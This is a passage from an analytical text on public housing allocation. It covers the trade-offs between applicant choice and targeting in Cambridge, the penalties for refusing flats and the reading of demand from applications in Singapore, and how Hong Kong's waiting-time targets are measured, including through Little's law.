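| Tenants in extreme need | 44.6% | 46.9% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Tenants in their first-choice development | 52.3% | 7.7% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Cash value per home per year | $15,243 | $10,406 | $22,318 | $14,617 |
| Average wait of those who get a home | 1,433 days | 786 days | 1,688 days | 643 days |

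The simulations show the conflict between matching and targeting that Arnosti and Shi derived in theory. When applicants can't choose their building, the flats go to poorer households, but few of those households get the building they wanted.

The loss in value is 32% in the draft and 35% in the published version, so both support the headline figure of "more than 30 percent." The other estimates changed considerably. The drop in tenants' mean income doubled, from about $1,350 to $2,740, and the cash value of a home under the one-choice system rose by nearly half. Arnosti and Shi, citing a 2018 version, report a gain from more choice of $1,557 per home per year. The corresponding difference in the table is $4,837 for the 2019 version and $7,701 for the 2021 version. An agency could reasonably rely on the proportional loss, but it should be wary of using any of these dollar figures in a budget.

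Contrary to the simple theory, a larger share of homes goes to people in extreme need when applicants can choose a neighbourhood but not a building (50.0% in the draft and 37.6% in the published version) than when they have no choice. A desperate applicant can pick the least popular neighbourhood and get a home before she drops off the list. Arnosti and Shi's model cannot produce this result because it treats all developments as equally popular.

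### How much inequality aversion justifies

Whether better targeting is worth the loss in value depends on the welfare weight that poorer households get. Waldinger doesn't pick one. He uses a family of social welfare functions that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970. If a household has Y a year to live on without public housing, and the home is worth g a year to it, housing it contributes

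[(Y + g)^(1−λ) − Y^(1−λ)] / (1 − λ)

to social welfare, or log(Y + g) − log(Y) when λ is 1. The number λ is the degree of inequality aversion. Take a home worth $10,000 a year to a household with $5,000 and also to a household with $20,000. At λ = 0 both gains count the same. At λ = 1 the poorer household's gain counts 2.7 times as much, and at λ = 2 it counts eight times as much.

Waldinger adds up these contributions and divides the total by the homes' cost to the authority, which he takes to be a market rent of $24,000 a year minus the rent tenants pay. In the draft's simulations, the best system at low aversion treats all incomes equally and lets applicants choose a development. At moderate aversion, it gives priority to households with incomes below $15,000 and still lets them choose. As aversion rises further, it keeps that priority but begins to restrict choice, and it removes choice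 altogether only at very high aversion. Cambridge's system is close to the best for any λ below about 1.2. At λ = 1.2, giving $1 to a household with an income of $10,000 is worth as much as giving $2.30 to one with an income of $20,000.

Giving priority to applicants with low recorded income improves targeting more than removing choice does. When applicants get one choice each, moving from equal priority to low-income priority raises the share of tenants in extreme need from 44.6% to 51.9% and slightly raises the cash value per home. Removing choice under equal priority raises that share by barely two points and cuts the cash value by a third. Waldinger therefore regards removing choice as a last resort, after an agency has used what it already knows about people's circumstances.

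For the published article, Waldinger also estimated how high λ must be for no choice to beat one choice under equal priority. The estimates ranged from about 1.7 to about 4 across four variants of the model. At 1.7, the planner would take $3.20 from a household on $20,000 to give $1 to a household on $10,000. At 4, she would take $16. Some people sincerely hold a preference for redistribution as strong as the first, but the second is hard to defend, so the case for removing choice depends a good deal on modelling details that few housing officials would ever see.

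Dividing by cost also changes which policy ranks higher, because poorer tenants pay less rent and each home they occupy costs the authority more. In the draft, low-income priority with one choice produces the most value per home, $15,444 against $15,243 under equal priority. Per dollar of cost, however, equal priority produces 82 cents of value and low-income priority 77. An AI allocator told to "maximize benefit" would put poor applicants first if benefit meant value per home, and treat them like everyone else if it meant value per dollar. Someone would still have to supply λ, although economists sometimes try to infer it from a government's past decisions, as in Mexico.

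### Why the Los Angeles combination loses

Los Angeles gave priority to households it considered economically self-sufficient and did not let applicants choose a development. Waldinger approximates this priority with one for households with incomes above $15,000. These are the draft's results from simulating that priority without choice, and three alternatives, in Cambridge.

| System | Cash value per home | Value per dollar of cost | Mean tenant income | Tenants in extreme need |
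|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income priority, no choice (Los Angeles) | $9,651 | $0.57 | $23,619 | 38.2% |
| Equal priority, one choice | $15,243 | $0.82 | $18,252 | 44.6% |
| Low-income priority, one choice | $15,444 | $0.77 | $13,505 | 51.9% |
| Low-income priority, no choice | $11,274 | $0.53 | $9,200 | 56.6% |

Low-income priority with one choice does better than the Los Angeles system in every column. A planner would therefore reject the Los Angeles system at any value of λ, from caring only about total value to caring only about the poorest. Economists call such an option dominated.

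Removing choice does harm, and its one benefit is that people with better alternatives may refuse an offer and make way for people without them. An agency that gives priority to higher-income households loses much of this benefit. Under high-income priority, removing choice even lowers the share of tenants in extreme need, from 40.0% to 38.2%, probably because poor applicants can no longer get in by choosing a development that better-off applicants avoid.

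Dominance is unusually useful for setting an objective, because people who disagree about redistribution can still agree to discard a dominated option. But it holds only for the kind of objective Waldinger tested. His function includes the extra rent that better-off tenants pay, which doesn't make up for how much less they gain from the home. It doesn't include any reward for working or any benefit from having tenants with a mix of incomes, and a Los Angeles official might have cared about those. The result also comes from Cambridge, and taking away choice would do less harm in Los Angeles if the developments there were much alike.

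### From choices to welfare

An applicant's choices show how she weighs buildings against each other and against a longer wait. As with Tokarski's menus of flats, her choices can't show how much she gains compared with another applicant.

Waldinger therefore has to set the scale of utility by assumption. He assumes that utility depends on the logarithm of a household's total resources, with the same coefficient for every household. Two households with the same total resources then get the same benefit from an extra 1% of income. The assumption is reasonable, but applicants' choices of building can't confirm or refute it.

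Given this scale, "count everyone equally" has two meanings. The model's formula for the cash value of a home is g = Y(e^G − 1), where Y is what the household has to live on and G is its gain in utility. If two households both have a G of 0.9, the home is worth about $14,600 a year to the one with $10,000 and $29,200 to the one with $20,000. Adding up cash values, which is the λ = 0 case, therefore gives the richer household's gain twice the weight, even though the two gains in utility are the same. At λ = 1, the welfare formula reduces to G, so the planner adds up the gains in utility themselves. The planner may choose a different system depending on whether people are counted equally in dollars or on the model's scale of well-being.

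Waldinger also makes an assumption that connects gains to need. A household may value assistance highly because its alternatives are terrible or because it likes public housing. Waldinger assumes the first. Among households with the same recorded characteristics, he takes those whose choices reveal a higher value of assistance to have less to live on without it. An extra dollar would therefore do them more good, or in economists' terms, they have a higher marginal utility of income. He says he would have liked separate data on people's alternatives, but none was available.

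He has a good defence of the assumption for his purpose. It makes choices as informative about need as they could be, so the simulations give an upper bound on how much removing choice could improve targeting. Even then, only a planner with a strong aversion to inequality would remove choice. If choices are a noisier sign of need, the case for removing it is even weaker.

The defence does not extend to ranking individuals. If an AI allocator estimated each household's value of assistance from its choices and moved the households with the highest values to the front, the assumption would have to hold for each household. Both explanations predict the same choices, so more records of choices wouldn't help. The agency would need other evidence, such as where people are sleeping.

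Households with a Black head made up half of the applicants but only a fifth of those eligible, and the model assigns them a much higher value of assistance than other households with the same income. The model treats that extra value as separate from the household's resources, so it raises the cash value of a home to them but not the weight given to their gains. If Black families apply more often because private landlords turn them away, their alternatives are worse than their incomes suggest, and the weight should be higher too. The waiting-list records can't show whether that is the reason.

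In the draft, Waldinger simulates a planner who knows every current applicant's preferences and alternatives and gives each vacant home to whoever places the highest cash value on it. The value per home is 17% higher than under low-income priority with one choice. Of the tenants, 61.7% come from extreme need, and only 23.5% get their first-choice development. So the planner's information helps mostly by identifying the people who badly want a home, even though the planner matches them to developments less well than an ordinary waiting list would.

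### The logarithm and the floor

The logarithm also led Arnosti and Shi to warn that the model in the 2018 version might have the advantage of choice built into it. The later versions add hidden resources to income before taking the logarithm, so some people can be much worse off than their records suggest. They also set the floor of $10 a day, partly to keep any single very poor simulated household from dominating the totals.

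The floor is statistically sensible, but it removes differences among the worst-off households. In the draft, 36% of eligible households have outside options at the floor, so in the model they are all equally badly off, whether they sleep in a car or in a crowded flat. Arnosti and Shi's argument for targeting depends on those differences. None of Waldinger's four variants uses the square root that Arnosti and Shi proposed. One variant does raise the floor, by assuming that every household needs at least $10,000 a year for housing. Under the one-choice system, the share of tenants in extreme need then rises from 29.7% to 55%. In this variant, only a planner with λ near 4 would remove choice, because so many tenants are already at the floor that removing choice can't raise their share much.

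### Applicants who respond to the rules

In the simulations, applicants can change their picks when the rules change, but their circumstances stay fixed. This is a serious omission under low-income priority, because an applicant earning $15,500 could qualify for priority by giving up little more than $500 a year, and the average tenant under that system values her home at more than $15,000 a year. Waldinger points out that she would have to keep her income down for a long time, since the average wait is over two years even with priority. He knew of no evidence on how applicants respond to a change in priorities. Until there is some, the finding that an agency can target by income with almost no loss applies only to applicants who don't change their circumstances to gain priority.

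The model also assumes that applying is no burden, so the same people apply whatever the rules are. In the model, a family that wants only one of the thirteen developments would still join a list that allows no choice, though in practice it might not bother. The records contained no data for estimating the burden of applying.

### Where the homes are

Waldinger takes the buildings as given, but their location affects who applies for them. In *Where to Build Affordable Housing?*, Cook, Li and Binder (2026) study flats built under the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, the largest American programme for new affordable housing. Private developers receive the credits, cap the rents and choose among eligible tenants with considerable discretion. Cook and colleagues link tax records, address histories and census responses for renters across the country, and estimate a model of housing choice for the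 Chicago area.

Cook and colleagues have no records of applications, so they learn what households want from the ordinary rental market, where people pay for what they choose. They then have to separate tenants' preferences from developers' decisions about whom to accept. Both affect who moves into a subsidised flat, but only tenants' preferences affect who moves out, so comparing move-ins with move-outs distinguishes the two.

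They also have evidence of need that doesn't come from housing choices, which Waldinger lacked: tenants' long-run income, education and parental income. On average, tenants in tax-credit housing are needier than other eligible households, which supports the idea that people who accept such housing tend to have worse alternatives. But in the quarter of neighbourhoods with the best schools, jobs and prospects, the average tenant looks much like a random eligible household. Tenants there are twice as likely as those in the bottom quarter to live in a household headed by a college graduate, and nearly three times as likely to be white and non-Hispanic, even though the rules on income and rent are the same. So whether willingness to live somewhere is a sign of need depends on the neighbourhood.

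Cook and colleagues attribute about 80% of the racial gap between tenants and eligible households, and about half of the gap in need, to households' preferences. Developers' screening accounts for the rest, and it favours applicants who are needier, Black or Hispanic. They caution that what they call preferences may include discrimination, the time and expense of searching, and not having heard about a flat. The Cambridge estimates for race have the same ambiguity, and it remains in this study despite much richer data.

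In their simulations, building a new flat in the top quarter of neighbourhoods instead of the bottom quarter raises the total benefit to tenants by $143 a month. For Black and Hispanic households, the benefit falls by $164 a month, mainly because they are less likely to get the flat. Five times as many white people with only moderate need apply, and they crowd out people who would have applied anywhere. An official would build in the better neighbourhood to maximize total tenant benefit, but probably not to maximize benefit to the neediest.

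The other effects are mixed. The implicit subsidy, which is the gap between the market rent and the rent the tenant pays, rises by more than tenants gain, from $218 to $700 a month. Children's future earnings rise by the equivalent of $221 a month, neighbours lose about $316 a month, and the city becomes less segregated. An objective could reasonably include any of these effects, and whoever picks the site has to decide which ones count.

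Allocation rules have less influence once a building has been built. Lower income limits bring in needier tenants at a higher cost but hardly change their racial mix. Replacing developers' screening with a fair lottery reduces targeting by need, because the screening had favoured needier applicants. Priority for people who already live in the neighbourhood raises total benefit, since it selects households that value the area more, but it also widens the differences between tenants in different neighbourhoods.

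## Singapore: penalising refusals and reading demand from applications

Singapore's Housing and Development Board (HDB) decides what to build and who gets it, and uses past applications to plan new flats. More than 80% of resident households live in government-built homes. Unlike the tenants in Cambridge, most have bought their homes, on 99-year leases at subsidised prices. In October 2023, for example, four-room flats in Kallang/Whampoa, close to the city centre, started at S$480,000, while comparable flats nearby resold for S$690,000 to S$850,000, according to HDB (2023).

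### Booking a flat before it exists

HDB used to run a first-come, first-served queue. Ferdowsian, Lee and Yap (2024) recount in *Build-to-Order* that the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s left HDB with a surplus of empty flats that were expensive to maintain. In 2001 it introduced Build-To-Order (BTO), under which people book flats before construction begins. Because people must reapply in each round, applications reflect current demand better than the old queue, which could include people who no longer wanted a flat.

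HDB launches several projects at a time, and a household can apply for one type of flat in one town. A computer ballot gives applicants queue numbers, with extra chances for some groups. HDB then invites applicants in that order to choose from the remaining flats, and ethnic quotas limit which flats each household can book. HDB starts building once buyers have taken 70% of a project.

Most flats go to "first-timers", broadly people who have not bought a subsidised home before. In the October 2023 round, HDB set aside at least 95% of the larger flats in two outlying towns for first-timer families.

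### The penalty for declining

An applicant who ignores an invitation to choose a flat, or accepts it but books nothing, gets a "non-selection count". Under the old rule, a first-timer family with two counts had to compete as second-timers for a year, according to the Ministry of National Development's *annual number of first timer Singaporean couples unsuccessful in their BTO applications*. Second-timers with two counts had to wait a year before applying again, according to MustShareNews' *HDB To Reserve More BTO Flats For First-Timers*.

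Since October 2023, one count has been enough to trigger either penalty. First-time single applicants also face the one-year ban. A first-timer family that wants a larger flat in an outlying town could spend its year as second-timers competing for no more than 5% of the supply.

HDB also made it harder to hold several places at once. Applicants whose queue number is within the number of flats on offer can't apply again until after their booking appointment. Anyone who gets a non-selection count loses any later application already under way. But HDB waives the count for people with ten or fewer BTO flats left to choose from, and it considers appeals.

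HDB's stated purpose in penalising refusals is to house people with urgent needs sooner. Limits on refusals can serve other purposes, such as desegregation under US federal rules.

Between 2012 and 2016, about two in five invited applicants booked no flat, according to the Ministry of National Development's *rejection by flat applicants* (2017). The rate was similar in 2021, ranging from 36.1% for four-room flats to 44.7% for two-room flats, according to the ministry's *HDB BTO applicants who declined to select their flat* (2023). The ministry's *Data on Durations between Application and Booking Dates for HDB BTO Flats* (2025) reports that it fell to about 19% over the first three rounds under the new rule. Because fewer people were declining, HDB cut its shortlist from three applicants per flat to two in February 2025.

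The penalty was still in force in September 2025, when the Ministry of National Development restated it in *waiving non-selection counts when final BTO unit price exceeds indicative price range* (2025). The main BTO changes announced in August 2026 concern eligibility and priority. The monthly income limit for families rose from S$14,000 to S$16,000, and first-timer families will get an extra ballot chance per child from February 2027 (Liew, *Higher income ceiling for BTO flats and ECs*, 2026).

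### What a refusal can mean

Applicants don't have to explain why they decline. The Ministry of National Development's *reasons for BTO non-selection and measures to exclude frivolous applications* (2023) lists the most common reasons they volunteer: the units they wanted had gone, they had decided to buy a resale flat, or they wanted to try a different round. Their circumstances may also have changed between application and booking. The median gap was 5.1 months in the first two rounds of 2024, long enough for a couple to separate or for one partner to lose a job.

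Let b be the value of the best flat still available to a household, r the value of its outside option, and f the value of keeping its current chances in future ballots. The household declines if r + f is greater than b. A refusal can therefore mean that the flat is a poor match (low b), that the household has somewhere decent to live (high r), or that it applied speculatively and expects to do better next time (high f). A change in the household's circumstances can alter all three.

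The penalty reduces only f. It barely affects a couple who have just bought a resale flat, because they have little use for future ballots. A couple sleeping in a relative's living room may decline because the remaining flats are too far from a parent they look after. They lose much more, because they still need a home from HDB. So the penalty can be harshest for people who refuse for reasons other than a lack of need.

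Penalising refusals does discourage some speculative applications, which is part of its purpose. *The Dynamic Allocation of Public Housing* (Lee, Ferdowsian and Yap, 2024) cites a 23-year-old student who skipped the February 2023 round to save her application for a popular neighbourhood in May. Her absence made room for someone else if she would have declined a flat in February. But she might have accepted one and been happy there, in which case the fear of losing a better chance kept her out of a home.

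The Ministry of National Development's *proposal to tighten BTO selection and allocation processes* (2024) calls holding several queue numbers or appointments "irresponsible behaviour". But it also describes 116 applicants who received invitations in two rounds. An applicant might draw a poor number, apply again as the rules allow, draw a good number, and then get a late invitation from the first round. Unless the waiver applies, she must book from what is left in the first round or lose her place in the second. If she refuses the first invitation, it is because HDB has already offered her a better chance in the second round.

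A parliamentary answer from February 2025 gives refusal rates for first-timers by queue position. The last column, calculated from the other three, estimates the share of invitations that went to people whose queue number exceeded the number of flats.

| Round | Declined, number within supply | Declined, number beyond supply | Declined, overall | Invitations beyond supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 16% | 53% | 20% | about 11% |
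| December 2023 | 12% | 35% | 14% | about 9% |
| February 2024 | 10% | 52% | 21% | about 26% |
| June 2024 | 10% | 45% | 17% | about 20% |

These figures, from the Ministry of National Development's *first-timer applicants not selecting BTO flats* (2025), are unusually informative because a ballot largely determines who is in each group. The groups differ somewhat because of priority schemes, but much of the gap probably reflects which flats were left to choose from. The waiver also makes it easier for people near the end of the queue to decline.

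The overall refusal rate can mislead even when the penalty stays the same. It rose from 14% in December 2023 to 21% in February 2024, although people with good queue numbers became slightly less likely to decline. With December's mix of queue positions, February's rate would have been about 14%.

### Two ways to halve refusals

The ministry credits the new rule with the fall in refusals from 40% to 19%, but other things changed too. The Ministry of National Development's *Allowing Unsuccessful First-time Flat Applicants Another Opportunity to Choose Flats* (2025) reports that first-timer families made 3.7 applications per flat in 2019 and 2.1 in 2024, and that the government raised grants for resale flats. Less competition gives applicants more choice at each appointment, which should reduce refusals, but it also improves their odds next time, which should increase them. The rule probably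 caused most of the fall, since the rate had stayed near 40% for years and fell by half as soon as the rule took effect.

A lower refusal rate does not show whether applicants are better off. Suppose that of 100 invited households, 60 used to book a flat and 40 refused. If 26 of the 40 stop applying and nobody else changes their behaviour, 14 of the remaining 74 households refuse, a rate of 19%. If instead all 100 still apply but 21 of the 40 now take a flat they would have turned down, 19 refuse and the rate is also 19%.

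In the first case, HDB fills its flats with fewer appointments, and the buyers are as well matched as before. Some of the 26 may have been timewasters, and others may have needed a home but been unwilling to risk the penalty. In the second case, about a quarter of buyers are in flats they would previously have declined, like Ben, who took flat Y to keep his place.

### When the builder follows applications

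Ferdowsian and colleagues study a different problem, which arises before anyone receives an invitation. Households may apply for a flat they don't most want because they expect to get it sooner. If the government then builds more of whatever people applied for, it misjudges which flats they most want.

The model has two kinds of flat, A and B. One household arrives each period, equally likely to prefer either kind, and joins the queue for A or for B. The government builds one flat per period and must choose which kind to build before seeing the newcomer's application. At least one household is always waiting, and a lottery decides who gets a flat when the queue for that kind is too long. A household gets h from the kind it prefers and l from the other, and loses c for each period it waits. The ratio γ = (h − l)/c is the number of extra periods it would wait for the kind it prefers.

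Suppose one household is waiting for an A flat, and the government always builds for whoever is waiting. A newcomer prefers B. If she joins queue B, she gets nothing this period. The government will build a B flat next period, but another newcomer might compete with her for it, so her expected wait is 4/3 periods. If she joins queue A, she has an even chance of getting a flat immediately, and her expected wait is 2/3 of a period. She therefore applies for the flat she wants only if γ is at least 2/3.

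If γ is lower, she and everyone after her join queue A. The government keeps building A flats, and half of the households end up in the wrong kind. Because no flat is empty and nobody applies for B, the policy appears from the application records to be working perfectly.

To avoid this, the government must sometimes build a B flat when the only household waiting has applied for A. The smallest probability that makes people who prefer B willing to apply for it is

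q = (2 − 3γ)/(6 − 2γ)

If γ is 0.4, q is about 15%. The share of households in the wrong kind of flat falls from 50% to about 4%, but there is an empty flat about 7% of the time. Following the queue is better only if the government puts less than about 13% of the weight on avoiding mismatches and the rest on avoiding vacancies.

In this model, a planner who wants to maximise households' total welfare should ignore their preferences if waiting does enough harm, which here means γ below about 0.23. Ferdowsian and colleagues suggest that this could justify American take-it-or-leave-it offers, like those in Providence, because the alternative there may be homelessness. Most applicants in Singapore, by contrast, can live with family or rent while they wait.

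Applications can understate or overstate demand for popular flats, depending on how supply is set. If supply doesn't respond to demand, popular flats are oversubscribed, and some people who want them apply for unpopular ones instead. If supply follows applications, people who want unpopular flats have the stronger reason to misreport, because they expect few to be built. A correction that works for one system could therefore make demand estimates worse in the other.

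The model also covers batching, which means collecting applications for longer and building several flats at once. With two periods' applications in each batch, people apply for what they want whenever γ is at least about 0.29, instead of 0.67. Ferdowsian and colleagues note that Singapore went from four rounds a year to three in 2024, after they had circulated their results. But batching makes people wait, and at a γ of 0.4 batching comes out ahead in their formula only if avoiding mismatches gets more than 95% of the weight. A planner who adds up households' welfare would give it about 29%. The case for fewer rounds therefore depends on caring far more about matching than applicants do, at least in this simple version.

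### Applications in practice

The model assumes that everyone who wins a flat takes it, which was far from true when 40% of invited applicants declined. Some evidence still supports its prediction of misreporting. In *Build to Order*, another version of the paper, Ferdowsian, Lee and Yap look for rounds in which fewer people applied for a type of flat than had lost the previous ballot for it. From these shortfalls they estimate that at least 6.4% of four-room flats and 10.2% of five-room flats went to households that would have preferred another type. The estimates depend on the assumption that the missing applicants switched types, but some could have bought a resale flat or skipped a round.

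HDB publishes application rates several times a day during each application window and recommends projects with lower rates to people who want better odds. This is good advice for a household, but it makes applications a worse guide to what people want because it encourages them to switch from the projects they prefer. HDB has rejected a register of interest because people who sign one do not commit to buying. A heavier penalty for declining a flat makes an application better evidence that a household will accept one, but not that the household applied for the flat it most wants.

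Flats in Sembawang North, a new neighbourhood in the north of Singapore, had low prices and short waits in the November 2026 round. Even so, first-timers filed only 0.7 applications per four-room flat and 0.4 per five-room flat, according to *Shorter waits, lower prices, few takers* (Liew, 2026). HDB says it will adjust supply there in line with demand.

First-timers are passing up flats in Sembawang North that they would almost certainly get, which is strong evidence that most of them don't want to live there yet. The nearest train station is a 15 to 20 minute walk away, and most of the planned amenities don't exist. But applications from second-timer families, singles and seniors have remained high. If HDB cuts supply sharply, people who want to live in Sembawang North may expect few chances and apply elsewhere, which would reduce recorded demand further.

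Building more flats doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues estimated a model on the 2012–2015 rounds and simulated 10% more flats in oversubscribed projects. Vacancies rose from 12% to 16% and waits didn't fall, because households passed up mediocre flats to try for better ones in the next round. When the simulation also let households rank flats that would become available later, vacancies fell to 10%. Waits fell by 8% for poorer households and 23% for richer ones, but resale prices rose by 9%.

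### Selective applicants, flats and kidneys

Francis Bloch and David Cantala's *Dynamic Assignment of Objects to Queuing Agents* (2017) models a waiting list whose members can refuse an offer and keep their place. People become choosier as they approach the front, because they get an earlier pick of whatever arrives. The same person can therefore seem easy to please or fussy depending on her place in the queue, just as the New York applicant's selectivity depended on her odds. As in New York, being choosy improves matches only to the extent that tastes differ.

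Refusing a flat in Singapore causes delay and expense, but the flat remains available, and another household can often book it before it is built. The Ministry of National Development's *HBD BTO applicants not choosing their flats and its operational impact* explains that HDB has to process the application and prepare the flat for a later sale.

A donated kidney deteriorates while doctors look for a recipient. If there is time for 24 offers, one after another, and each patient has a 95% chance of refusing a mediocre kidney, there is a 29% chance that nobody takes it in time. If each patient's chance of refusing were 90%, that figure would be 8%. A designer might therefore want patients to be less selective, even if some of them could have had a better kidney by waiting. The designer also can't order more kidneys of a particular blood type, so the rules for making offers matter a great deal.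 Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that better rules could help patients as much as an 18.2% increase in donors would.

An AI allocator rewarded for reducing refusals might be useful for kidneys that would otherwise go to waste, but the same objective for flats would favour inviting people who have to accept whatever they are offered.

### Training on acceptances and refusals

The ministry once made a forecast that depended on how often applicants refused flats under the old penalty. In November 2022, the Ministry of National Development's *First-Timer Singaporean Couples Unsuccessful in BTO Applications Multiple Times Since 2018* advised that applicants had a good chance of a flat when there were no more than 1.7 applicants for each one. If 40% of invited applicants decline, each flat can be offered to an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, applicants. At a refusal rate of 19%, that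 average falls to about 1.2, so with 1.7 applicants per flat and equal ballot chances, an applicant would have about a 73% chance of getting one.

A prediction model trained on the years before 2023 would probably have made the same mistake. It could still have passed a test on data held back from those years, because that data would also reflect the old penalty.

Retraining on newer records would improve the forecast, but it wouldn't reveal why people accept. A system that treated every booking as a sign that the buyer liked the flat would count people who booked only to avoid the penalty as satisfied. If it didn't know which flats were left at each appointment, it could mistake an applicant with a bad queue number for a fussy one. A long run of failed applications is also ambiguous, since the ministry says that most first-timer families with three or more failures had turned down an earlier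 chance to book.

HDB could separate some of these explanations by waiving the penalty for a random sample of invited applicants and telling them only when they arrive to choose a flat. If they declined more often than other invited applicants, the difference would show how many people were accepting flats because of the penalty. The experiment would not count people who were too worried about the penalty to apply.

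## Hong Kong: waiting time as an official target

About 30% of people in Hong Kong rent a public flat, and every quarter the government publishes how long new tenants waited for theirs. The city's first chief executive, Tung Chee-hwa, promised to cut the average wait to three years. A target like this depends heavily on whose waiting is counted and when the wait is considered over.

### What the clock counts

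The Hong Kong Housing Authority's *Average Waiting Time for Public Rental Housing (PRH)* measures waiting time from when a household registers to its first offer of a flat. It excludes "frozen" periods, such as when the applicant is in prison or has asked to wait for relatives to arrive. The published average covers families and elderly people living alone who moved into a public flat in the previous 12 months.

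A household that turns down its first offer can wait for another, but the extra time doesn't count toward the target. The target therefore gives officials no reason to press people into accepting a first offer. It does give them a reason to make that offer early, even if few people would want the flat, though there is no sign that the authority does this.

The Housing Bureau's *Composite Waiting Time for Subsidised Rental Housing in 2025* reports that 5,900 applications were frozen at the end of 2025. Nearly all of these households had not yet met the rule that at least half their members must have lived in Hong Kong for seven years. They keep their place in the queue while their applications are frozen, but the average waiting time excludes those months.

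The average also leaves out non-elderly single people, who apply under a separate points system. They had about 80,600 applications open in September 2026, compared with 96,100 in the main queue, according to the Housing Bureau's *Composite Waiting Time for Subsidised Rental Housing* (2026). The average leaves out everyone who is still waiting, too. At the end of 2025, 41,500 households in the main queue had waited more than three years without an offer of an ordinary public flat, and 8,000 of them had waited more than six.

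Even among households that got homes, few waited close to the average time. Of the 26,200 that moved in during 2025, 10,700 had waited more than six years and 5,800 had waited three years or less. Only about a quarter had waited between four and six years.

### From three years to four and a half

The Hong Kong Housing Authority's *Special Analysis of the Housing Situation of General Applicants* (2018) still gave the official target as a first offer at "around three years on average", although the actual average had been above three years since 2014. *房署大話呃市民 輪候承諾冇兌現*, a 2016 protest statement by the Society for Community Organization, accused officials of deceiving applicants. The group argued that officials knew how many flats they planned to build and how many people were waiting, so they must have known the target was out of reach. In 2021 the housing minister conceded that meeting it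 might take 10 to 20 years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong lawmakers demand government shorten 20-year projection*.

By March 2022 the average wait was 6.1 years. That autumn the new chief executive, John Lee, announced a target of 4.5 years by 2026–27. Lin reports in *Government aims to cut waiting time for public housing to 3 years* that Lee's housing secretary, Winnie Ho, said three years was still the goal. But the 4.5-year target applied to a new measure, the Composite Waiting Time, which also counts moves into Light Public Housing. This is a programme of about 30,000 temporary homes, some in converted schools, meant mainly for people who have waited at least three years for an ordinary flat. A Legislative Council brief, *關於簡約公屋的背景資料簡介* (2023), describes it as a response to a short-term shortage and gives an estimated cost of HK$32.1 billion. For ordinary flats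 alone, the government promised only to keep the average wait to about six years.

The first tenants moved into Light Public Housing in 2025, and the two averages then separated.

| 12 months to | Composite (years) | Ordinary flats only (years) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| September 2025 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| December 2025 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| March 2026 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| June 2026 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
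| September 2026 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The government has met its target, and it describes the result as a fall of 1.7 years from the peak of 6.1. But that peak was an average for ordinary flats alone, because Light Public Housing didn't exist yet. The average for ordinary flats has fallen by 0.8 years from the peak, and it hasn't fallen since the end of 2024. The composite's whole drop since then, from 5.3 years to 4.4, therefore comes from counting the temporary homes.

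But the composite can fall without anyone getting a permanent home sooner. This happened in early 2026. Au's *Long and short-term subsidised public rental housing wait falls below 5 years* reported a composite of 4.7 years and an unchanged 5.6 years for ordinary flats. A government news report, *公屋綜合輪候時間創十年新低* (2026), gives an average wait of 2.8 years for Light Public Housing in the year to September. The three averages imply that about a third of the households counted had moved into temporary homes.

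The government replies that the composite gives a fuller picture of what it does for people in bad housing. In an August 2026 release, the Housing Bureau estimates that a household in Light Public Housing saves more than HK$50,000 a year in rent compared with a subdivided private flat. The government also says permanent supply is growing. The acting housing secretary expects more than 36,000 completions in 2026/27, the most in 25 years, as 陳 reports in *公屋綜合輪候4.4年創新低 黃偉綸稱有信心達標* (2026).

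This is a good defence of the temporary homes but a weaker defence of the composite as a target. A family that leaves a subdivided flat after three years is better off, and a measure that ignored this would be incomplete. But the family still needs a permanent home, and once it moves into a temporary one, the composite treats it like a family in permanent housing. The Housing Bureau rightly publishes both figures, but the 4.5-year target applies only to the composite, the one that temporary homes can lower.

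### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose 120,000 households are on a list. Each year 24,000 join, 24,000 get homes and nobody leaves for any other reason. Between them, the households on the list add 120,000 years of waiting every year. If the list is stable, the 24,000 who leave must take the same amount of waiting with them, which is five years each on average. This is Little's law, named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961:

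number waiting = number leaving per year × average wait

The formula doesn't include the order of service. If the agency serves people in order of registration, everyone waits five years. If half the new applicants are urgent cases who get a home after one year, the other half wait nine. If the agency draws names at random, about one household in twenty waits more than 15 years. The average is five years in all three cases, because reordering only moves waiting from some people to others.

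An extra 6,000 homes a year for four years would cut the list to 96,000 and, once the list had settled, the average wait to four years. But the average would fall by just as much if 24,000 households gave up and left. In 2025 Hong Kong's main list shrank by 12,300 applications, although the number of households that moved into ordinary flats exceeded new registrations by only about 6,200. The other 6,100 or so left in some other way. Some may have bought a home or begun to earn too much to qualify, and others may have given up.

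The agency can also redefine the wait so that it ends when someone moves into temporary housing. Suppose it opens 8,000 temporary homes a year for people who have waited three years, while the 24,000 people who get permanent homes still wait five. The average over all 32,000 moves is then 4.5 years, although nobody gets a permanent home any sooner.

Little's law also shows how far away the three-year target is. In 2025, 20,700 households in the main queue moved into ordinary flats. At that pace, an average wait of three years would require a list of about 62,000, but the list had 106,300 at the end of the year. This is only a rough guide, because the law assumes a stable list and Hong Kong's is shrinking.

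The law also requires every household's wait to be counted in the average eventually. Hong Kong's published figure covers only people who got homes in the past year, so it can change with the order in which people are housed. The average reached 6.1 years in early 2022 partly because the authority had housed many people who had been waiting a long time, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong experts question next leader's plan to cut queue* (2022). In the second quarter of 2026 the composite rose by 0.1 years. The bureau attributed this to the share of the past year's homes in urban and "extended urban" districts, which rose from 69% to 74%. Waits in those districts are more than a year longer than in the outlying New Territories.

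The bureau called such increases in the average for ordinary flats "a positive sign" that it was clearing the backlog, and it was probably right. But if officials treat a rise as progress on the backlog and a fall as progress on waiting times, they can't use the average to recognize when they are doing badly.

### When the wait for a good match jumps

Little's law does not show whether people get homes that suit them. *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* (Leshno, 2022) studies how fluctuations in queue length lead people to accept unsuitable ones.

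His model has two kinds of home, A and B, which become available one at a time and at random. In the simplest case, the two kinds are equally common and half of the applicants prefer each. The list never runs out of applicants. The agency offers each home to applicants in order, and an applicant who declines keeps her place. The kind she prefers is worth v to her, and the other kind is worth nothing except that it ends her wait. Each period of waiting lowers her payoff by c, so she will wait at most v/c periods for the kind she prefers.

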